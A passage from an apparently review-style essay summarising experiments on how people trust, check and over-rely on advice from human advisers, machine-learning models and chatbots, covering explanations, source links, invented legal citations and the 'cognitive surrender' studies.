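In the second experiment, with another 46 participants, Pescetelli and Yeung separated advisers' accuracy from their agreement with participants. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants on only 60% of trials, because it usually disagreed when they were wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed with them on 80% of trials. This adviser agreed on 83% of the trials participants got wrong and 79% of those they got right, so its agreement should have made them slightly less confident.

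Without feedback, participants said they trusted advisers more when the advisers agreed with them more often, and accuracy showed no effect on this reported trust. They did change their answers slightly more in response to accurate advisers, perhaps because they considered how sure they had been when an adviser disagreed. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did, but participants still preferred advisers that agreed with them.

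Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same tendency with computer models. Their 301 participants first made 20 speed-dating predictions that most people make confidently, though most get six of the 20 wrong. Three versions of the model were each right on 14 of the 20 but agreed with participants' predictions 45%, 67% or 90% of the time. Participants then made ten harder predictions, for which all three versions gave the same advice.

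People whose model had agreed with them most thought it was more accurate, and switched to its answers more often, than people whose model had agreed with them least. They also followed it more often when it was wrong. The model that agreed most did so largely by repeating people's own mistakes, so it was the least useful as a second opinion.

When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and revealed the model's accuracy after the first 20 predictions, earlier agreement no longer had a clear overall effect. Participants followed the model more when its reported accuracy was 80% than when it was 50%. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate may have begun to doubt themselves. Such doubt would be sensible because, if errors are independent, a user who agrees half the time with a model that is right 80% of the time will be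 right only half the time herself.

A third experiment suggested that confidently disagreeing with a model does not always lead people to rely on it less. Participants who mostly agreed with the model on questions they felt sure about relied on it less if they also disagreed with it on other such questions. Among those who mostly agreed with it on questions they felt unsure about, confident disagreement made no clear difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. This evidence is weaker because the analysis left out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

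The same problem occurs with language models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how often an assistant was right. With feedback after each question, people's trust came to match the assistant's record. Without feedback, its record did not affect how persuasive it was on the final question, and people rated accurate and inaccurate assistants almost the same. Participants still seem to have found true claims somewhat more persuasive than false ones, even before the assistant had any record. They could therefore judge individual answers to some extent, but without feedback they did not learn how reliable the assistant was over many questions.

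*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also considers why Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had learned more. They could use the confidence an adviser expressed when it agreed with them, a cue that may have been missing from the experiment with language models. The difference may therefore depend more on what an adviser reveals about its confidence than on whether it is a person or a machine.

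People can do much better with an aid even when they accept most of its errors, as the junior auditor did. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people solved 24.6% of reasoning puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's predictions. When the AI was wrong, they recovered from its mistake in 16% to 38% of cases. The rate varied with the information that came with the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

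### When people can choose not to check

Participants in most of these experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the aid's, so they always had something to compare it with. Outside the laboratory, people can skip that step. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated what might happen if checking is a separate action that takes effort.

In the simulation, 400 artificial users face 100 tasks in turn. On each task, a user can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer or check that answer. Checking takes more effort on harder tasks. Users choose mainly according to how accurate they believe the AI is, and they learn whether its answer is correct only if they check it. If they accept it unchecked, they still update their opinion of the AI, but less strongly and with a bias towards thinking the answer was good.

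A user who trusts the AI checks less, and so collects less of the evidence that could show her trust was misplaced. The inequality in the first section counted only the harm that a check prevents on the current task. A check also adds to the aid's track record, which can improve later decisions. The users in the simulation ignore this benefit, so they may check too little even when each decision looks sensible on its own.

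Biswas then let users see how often their neighbours accepted answers unchecked, and made doing so more attractive as more neighbours did it. With the same poor AI and hard tasks, users checked 29% of the time without this social pressure and 0.2% of the time at the highest level tested. A measure of overreliance that gives more weight to worse errors rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

At a moderate level of social pressure, users checked 4% of the time. Biswas compared three remedies:

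| Change to the simulation | Share of decisions with a check | Average loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Users see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaker social pressure to accept | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |

Reducing the effort of checking was the least effective remedy, but the comparison depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Seeing others check was set to have more than three times the influence of seeing others accept, and Biswas notes that weaker settings produce only partial recovery. A separate analysis found that when the AI was poor and tasks were hard, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor tested. The simulation therefore gives little reason to dismiss easier checking, though it suggests that this may not be enough if everyone else is accepting answers without checking.

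The simulation also makes learning easier than it is for many chatbot users. A simulated user who checks an answer always learns whether it was right, even if she lacks the skill to correct it. Looking up a stored fact works in roughly this way. But when the metformin patient checks a dose, she might only get an opinion little better than a guess, and she would learn slowly from it, as the table of agreement rates shows.

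### Which assumptions fail for aids that reason

Of the four assumptions behind monitoring through experience, the best supported is that a user's trust changes with her experience of the aid. People's trust changed whether or not they saw scores. Without scores, however, it tended to depend on whether the aid agreed with them, which can make people trust an aid more because it shares their mistakes.

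An aid's failures can go unnoticed when nobody scores its answers and the results do not show whether they were right, as with much medical advice. Even when failures can be seen, a user who rarely checks will miss them, and rare errors can take hundreds of outputs to notice.

Users vary in how far they have an independent trace to compare with the aid's answer. An expert who answers first, knows roughly how accurate she is and makes different mistakes from the aid can learn a good deal about its reliability from a few dozen disagreements. Someone who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions might need years of comparisons to learn as much. A user who guesses, or who adopts the aid's answer before thinking of her own, learns nothing from the comparison.

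An aid's past reliability can mislead its users, for example when someone has altered a file they rely on. This is a particular risk with chatbots because users can ask them such varied questions, and a chatbot's record on questions users can judge may not apply to questions they cannot. A recent score on similar questions, from someone who knows the answers, would deal with most of these problems. With such a score, a user can monitor an aid that reasons and an aid that stores facts about equally well, even if she cannot check any of the inferences herself.

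## Whether explanations let people catch a wrong inference, 2002 to 2024

A user without such a score might still be able to judge an inference if the machine showed the steps that led to it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their outputs, have hoped that people could check those steps.

Suppose the chatbot tells the metformin patient that the usual maximum is 2,550 mg, that her kidneys filter less than they should, that weak kidneys call for half the dose, and that half of 2,550 is 1,275. She can check the maximum on the label, her filtration rate on her chart and the division on a calculator, and all three are correct. But the European limits require a reduction of more than half, and she can't tell that from the explanation. Having confirmed three of the four steps, she may feel surer of the dose than before she asked for reasons.

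### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they understand how things work much better than they do, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items than before.

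People were much less overconfident about facts such as national capitals, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil's (2003) review of this work described people's ratings of such knowledge as well calibrated. Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion in American second and fourth graders, roughly seven to ten years old, when they judged their understanding of mechanical devices. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

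One possible cause, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts interact. Learners also seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, without testing the idea, that belief in a source's authority may lead people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

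Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia usually knows that she can't, so she looks it up. But if she reads a chatbot's reasons for a dose and feels that she understands them, she may think she has checked the dose. That feeling is weak evidence that she would have noticed a mistake. She could test herself by putting the explanation away and writing down why each step follows from the one before. The metformin patient would probably get stuck at the halving and realize she had not checked that step, but she still would not know whether it was wrong.

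Rozenblit and Keil asked people about their knowledge of devices but did not test whether they could spot a false explanation. To study how often a machine's reasons mislead people, other researchers have given participants AI advice that was sometimes wrong.

### Reasons that made advice more convincing

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions, but such an improvement does not by itself show that explanations helped people catch errors. In a study by Lai and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

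Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either could alone, which they call complementary performance. They chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. The studies involved 1,626 people, around 100 in most conditions.

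Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the law questions, so they adapted explanations from a test-preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same concise style, which chatbots can now do on request.

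On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the AI's reasons. On all three tasks, people and the AI together did better than either could alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the answer and confidence score.

The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already showed participants where mistakes were likely. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was least confident about, so 28% of those answers were wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. An explanation could add something only by helping participants work out which of the low-confidence answers were wrong.

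On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The detection rate h and the false-alarm rate f both fell, which means people became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the warning in Pereira and colleagues' experiments made people better at telling false words from genuine ones.

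The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious errors.

They also gave reasons for the AI's two most likely answers, either every time or only when it was unsure. People agreed less readily with doubtful answers, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Someone who suspects an answer is wrong still has to find the right one. Explanations written or selected by a person did not significantly help either.

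Few people seem to have used the explanations as a check. The researchers analysed some participants' descriptions of their approach. Of those who had explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to validate the AI's reasoning. Many of the others used them to read faster or considered them alongside their own opinion.

### Paths through a maze

Ignoring an explanation can be sensible if following it takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this might account for many of the disappointing results. If so, explanations that made checking much easier should reduce overreliance. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to decide which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze.

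The researchers simulated an AI that suggested the right exit for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. A person might have to search much of a 2,500-square grid to solve one of the largest mazes, but could check the AI's answer just by following the highlighted path.

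| Change | Maze | Estimated fall in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
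| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These estimates come from statistical models and are not percentages. They appear to be in log-odds. If so, people's odds of accepting a wrong exit in the largest mazes were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. The interval for the small mazes is wide, so the path may have made some difference there too.

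The written directions listed each move ("left, up, right"). They described the same kind of route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people who read these directions accepted wrong exits about as often as those who had no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything a user needs to check an answer and still not help if checking takes too much work.

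In the inequality from the first section, the highlighted path reduces the effort of a check, c, and the bonus raises the loss from accepting a wrong answer, L. The bonus experiment tests motivation better than LaCour and colleagues' gift cards do, because the same people worked at both rates of pay, in random order. Its result suggests that people who are able to check still accept some wrong answers because checking does not seem worth the effort.

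In another study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made errors even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit, but a group that small would avoid the mistake entirely about 5% of the time even if 18% of people were liable to make it. The design would also be hard to use outside the laboratory, because a machine that could detect when its path had crossed a wall could reject the answer itself.

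The researchers had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the sentence containing the AI's answer highlighted. They stopped early because the effects did not seem large, and later noted that many participants had skimmed the passages for key words. The facts were probably so easy to find that highlighting them saved little work. This fits their theory, but they chose the maze task after another task had shown little effect.

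### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. This rule would explain both the failures and the successes. A person who makes the final decision on individual cases will be as accurate as the AI if she accepts every recommendation, and as accurate as she is alone if she ignores them all. To do better than both, she has to know which recommendations to accept. Fok and Weld concluded that most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer without showing whether it is right.

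To show how valuable verification can be, they imagined an aid that is right only 10% of the time but whose right answers a user can always recognise. A user who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those answers, solve the rest herself, and be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). By the same formula, a user who is right 60% of the time alone would reach 96% with an aid that is right 90% of the time. If she had only the layperson's check from the first section, which flags 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and solved every flagged case herself, she would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% if she accepted every answer.

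Two of Fok and Weld's examples use highlighted text. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. That sentence is a stored fact, so reading it settles the question. In the other, an AI judges whether a film review is positive. The review opens with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The AI answers "positive" and highlights the praise. The explanation looks sound because the highlighted words are positive, and the user can discover the mistake only by reading the rest of the review.

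A user can check a path through a maze even if nobody recorded the answer beforehand. If every move is legal, the path proves that a route exists, but an illegal path does not prove that there is no route. A path to one of three exits is also not enough to show which exit has the shortest route, because it gives the user little information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest path to each.

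A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, and a user who notices the flaw may wrongly reject the answer. No explanation can settle some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on things neither the user nor the AI can know. Even when an answer can be verified, the user needs enough knowledge to recognise it as right, which is one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability.

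Fok and Weld supported their rule with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened without explanations, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. People working with an AI can therefore outperform either alone without verifying individual answers, as long as they have some other sign of which ones to doubt.

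This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also counted a quiz-game study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, although an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it among studies where people using the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

The systems in these experiments were mostly text classifiers and simulations, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current models. The 2026 reasoning-puzzle experiment described in the previous section gives the rule limited support, because the information that came with an AI's prediction did not significantly change how often people recovered from its mistakes.

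### What faithful explanations might teach

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification is unfaithful, but others may still be able to use it to check the answer. A list of all of a large model's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check a particular prediction.

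Suppose a chatbot guesses that the metformin patient's limit is 1,000 mg, then finds the European rule and cites it as the reason. This explanation misrepresents how the chatbot chose the dose, but she can look up the rule. If the chatbot instead says that it halved the American maximum because halving is a common adjustment, the explanation may be faithful and still not help her judge the dose.

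However, people often use the same aid many times, and they may learn from faithful explanations where it tends to fail. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations could help people understand an AI's abilities better over time. They note that experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model that had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Experts could see how the model used each piece of information, so they suspected that this pattern was misleading. A doctor who knew about the pattern could be wary of the model's predictions for patients with asthma, even if she could not verify any of them.

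Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of all cases, but one case in ten has a recognisable feature, and the aid is wrong in 60% of those. A user who learned this and rejected every answer in cases with the feature would catch 60% of the aid's errors and reject only 4.4% of its right answers. That is much better than the layperson's 30% and 20%, and she would not have to judge any answer on its merits.

To learn this from explanations, though, she would need to recognise the flaw. Medical experts could see that treating asthma as a good sign was odd, but the metformin patient has no reason to object to halving a dose. The explanations would also have to be faithful, since she could learn from invented reasons to watch for the wrong failures.

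The experiments on explanations provide little evidence about such learning. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants no feedback after the training phase, and recommended studying people who use a system for a long time. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants learned to ignore the AI over 50 reviews, but they found out after each review whether they were right, so they could have learned this without reading any explanations.

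## Checking sources and checking reasoning in language-model answers, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot's answer often includes links to sources and an argument. A user can open a link to see whether a fact matches the source, or read through the argument to see whether the conclusion follows. Since 2023, researchers have studied both kinds of check in people who use language models, so the two are easier to compare than in the earlier experiments with word lists and prescribing alerts.

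### Reading sources or reading an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, giving each person 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Checking a claim required combining facts stored in at least two Wikipedia sentences. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons.

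The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third group saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written after receiving the same ten paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| | Claim only | Ten paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
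| Right judgements, all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Right judgements, where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Right judgements, where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | not compared | 2.5 | 1.0 |

People given explanations were as accurate as people given paragraphs and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so the mistakes do not seem to have made them pause. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. With 16 people in each group, the figures for wrong explanations have standard errors of about 6 percentage points.

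Readers of explanations rejected 35% of the wrong verdicts (the detection rate) and 13% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). About 17% of the verdicts they accepted were wrong, compared with 22% of all the verdicts they saw. They would have been right slightly more often, 78% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict.

For nearly one claim in five, the paragraphs lacked at least one of the sentences needed to check it. Even so, people who read them were 19 percentage points more accurate than people who read explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, though 8 points less accurate when it was right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, explanations would lead to more correct judgements overall as long as fewer than about 30% of them were wrong. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and a more accurate model would make explanations look better by this measure even if readers were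 no better at catching its mistakes.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies with the remaining groups. One group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the other read both the paragraphs and the explanation. Both groups relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was significantly more accurate than the group that read only the paragraphs.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

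Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for people checking a language model's work. The model had extracted five pieces of information, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. All its answers were right, so the researchers asked it to write plausible wrong ones and mixed these in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. They then recruited 162 members of the public. A third received the full article, a third received the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third received a model's explanation of the answer.

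| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Right judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (h) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected (f) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If f is the share of correct answers rejected and h is the share of wrong answers rejected, the share of right judgements is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3h and the share of answers accepted is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − h). Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6h − 0.3, which gives h. The results are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers was an average across participants.

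People with the full article caught nearly twice as many wrong answers as people with explanations. The explanation group rejected hardly any right answers, however, so the two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

At lower error rates, overall accuracy would be even more misleading. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, readers of the full article would miss about 13 wrong answers and reject about 87 right ones. Readers of explanations would miss about 30 and reject about 18, making about half as many mistakes. But the full article would be the better choice if missing a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, leaving aside the extra 20 seconds it takes per answer.

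People in the explanation group could not open the article, so they had little to check the answers against. The researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong, but they had actually asked the model to justify the answer it received. Participants therefore had reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion, when it was closer to agreement from a follower of Goldman's guru, who accepts whatever the guru says. The model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong despite these instructions, which may account for some of the errors that people caught.

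Irons and colleagues also separated short answers, such as a location, from answers that summarised a larger part of the article. People were less accurate overall when judging summaries. The kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, but on summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article and accepted more of the answers.

The comparison between short answers and summaries supports the mildest version of the verification asymmetry, in which some outputs take more work to check than others. It provides little evidence about checking reasoning, because readers could check a summary against the text. For example, one article reported that a feeding programme had increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%, while the incorrect summary put the rise in breeding success at 35%. The comparison was also exploratory and used only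 15 items.

### Whether people open the source

A source can help users check an answer only if they open it. Most studies record people's final decisions, which do not show whether they checked the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that give people false information, distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully and relying on it. All 18 studies it lists examine reliance, but only six examine verification.

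*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers but reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

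The sources seem to have helped even though few people read them. Participants in that experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than what was on the pages. The researchers had vetted the sources for accuracy, so anyone who opened one could find the correct information, which is not guaranteed with links in an ordinary chatbot's answer.

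In an experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants assessed verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and could click to reveal two documents for each claim. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

Ease of access probably explains part of the difference, but the task may also have encouraged people to read. Participants knew they had to assess the AI, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. In pilot sessions, when people only had to say whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a time limit of five minutes per claim.

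Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore fairly good at telling the two apart, but choosing to do more research does not mean that a participant had found a mistake. A cautious participant could have avoided using any wrong verdicts by choosing more research every time.

Explanations discouraged people from reading the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing the two. An explanation may do less harm when readers have something to check it against. People in the explanation groups of the other two experiments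 did not.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, so participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, although statistics are only as reliable as the person who supplied them. Participants could see whether the AI had represented the evidence fairly, but they had little way to tell whether the evidence was true.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people decide whether and how to check a chatbot's answers. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing the chatbot's answer to each, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. They could search the web or use another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some participants checked every time and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already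 thought of chatbots rather than on the particular answer. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This may be because the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results for each question, so someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. They had first planned to use questions that earlier models had got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote questions on which sources conflicted or matched only part of what was asked. As models improve, more of their remaining factual errors may be ones that a quick search would also miss.

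### Citations that do not exist or do not fit

The best-known examples of people skipping an easy check involve lawyers. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-generated filings that cited invented cases. The courts treated the invented citations as professional failures to verify sources, not as excusable errors by a tool.

A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by searching for it, which is the easiest of the four grades of check. The search would catch nearly every invented case and raise few false alarms, so by the inequality in the first section, it is worth doing whenever q·L is greater than c. If a search costs 1 unit and filing an invented case costs 1,000, searching is worthwhile even if only one citation in 500 is invented. The lawyers in these court cases had the skill to check, so they failed by not checking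 rather than by checking and missing the mistake. We can't tell from these court cases how common the failure is, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it never comes before the court.

Customers may not have to check what a company's chatbot tells them. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site.

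Confirming that a source exists does not show that it supports the answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for and against the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT cited Voyager 2's visit in 1989 and discussions of future missions, and concluded that more than one spacecraft had visited. It also treated the figure of 14 known moons as contradicting the claim. A reader who checked only these facts would have found them correct. To reject the conclusion, she had to notice that a mission under discussion has not visited anywhere and that 14 is more than 13.

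An AI can also quote a source accurately but reverse its meaning. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The headline of one document in the evidence denied that a professor had said this. In one explanation, the AI listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from that headline as agreeing with the claim. A user who searched the document for the quotation would have found it, but would have needed to read the rest of the headline to see the problem.

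A careful reader could catch both mistakes. Some misuses of sources are harder to recognise, such as the references in the antibiotic study that did not suit the patient's age. Similarly, a legal client could confirm that a case exists and contains a quoted sentence, but might not know that the court decided it on facts quite unlike her own.

General reminders to be careful seem to help little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people became better at finding errors when given descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Pereira and colleagues' more specific warning had a similar effect.

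### Wrong answers to easy problems

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures people's willingness to question an answer that comes to mind quickly. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people conclude that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

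Someone who could not set up that equation could still check the 10-cent answer by adding a dollar to get the price of the bat, then adding the price of the ball. But she would have to test both conditions. A 10-cent ball and a one-dollar bat add up to $1.10, so someone who checks only the total would miss that the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems of this kind, reworded so that fewer participants would recognise them. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, including a small online sample. People with access to an AI assistant could consult it as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

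In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15). People with access consulted the assistant on only a little over half of the trials, and these figures include the trials on which they did not.

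Access also made people more confident in their answers, with a mean rating of 77% against 65% without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more of the faulty trials, so they apparently had not noticed how often the assistant was wrong.

Accounts of these experiments report that people accepted either 80% or 73% of the assistant's wrong answers. Both figures count only trials on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. The higher figure (79.8%) comes from the first experiment alone, while the lower one (73.2%) covers all the experiments, including those in which some people worked under time pressure or for money. Across all the experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong on 7.1%.

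Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they infer the lack of scrutiny from people's final answers. A participant who worked on a problem, checked only the total and missed the mistake would also count as having surrendered.

Many participants would also have been wrong on their own. The assistant made the same mistakes that people tend to make, so a user whose first thought was 10 cents would have seen the same answer from the assistant and might have taken it as confirmation. A mistake that conflicted with people's intuitions might have been easier to catch.

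The results of the first experiment allow a rough estimate of how much of their own ability people failed to use. When the assistant was right, people consulted it on 54.4% of trials and followed it on 92.7% of those. If nobody who rejected a right answer solved the problem, people who did not consult it must have been right (71.0 − 0.544 × 92.7) / 0.456, or about 45% of the time. The group with no assistant had almost the same accuracy, so people do not seem to have saved the assistant for problems they could not solve. On their own, they would probably have solved about 46% of the problems they asked it about, but when it was wrong, they solved at most 20% of them.

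By this estimate, in about a quarter of the trials where people consulted a faulty assistant, they got wrong a problem they could have solved alone. In about half of these trials, they would have been wrong anyway. Even then, many of them could presumably have caught the wrong answer by doing the addition, because checking one of these problems is easier than solving it.

The third experiment, with 450 people, provides better evidence that they could have caught more. Half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right.

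| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was wrong (h) | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was right (f) | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the problem with no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the problem when the available assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received payment and feedback caught about twice as many errors and rejected fewer right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had not been taught how to solve such problems, so most of the extra detections presumably came from skill they already had. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Feedback may have helped by showing people that the assistant was often wrong, though payment alone helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks.

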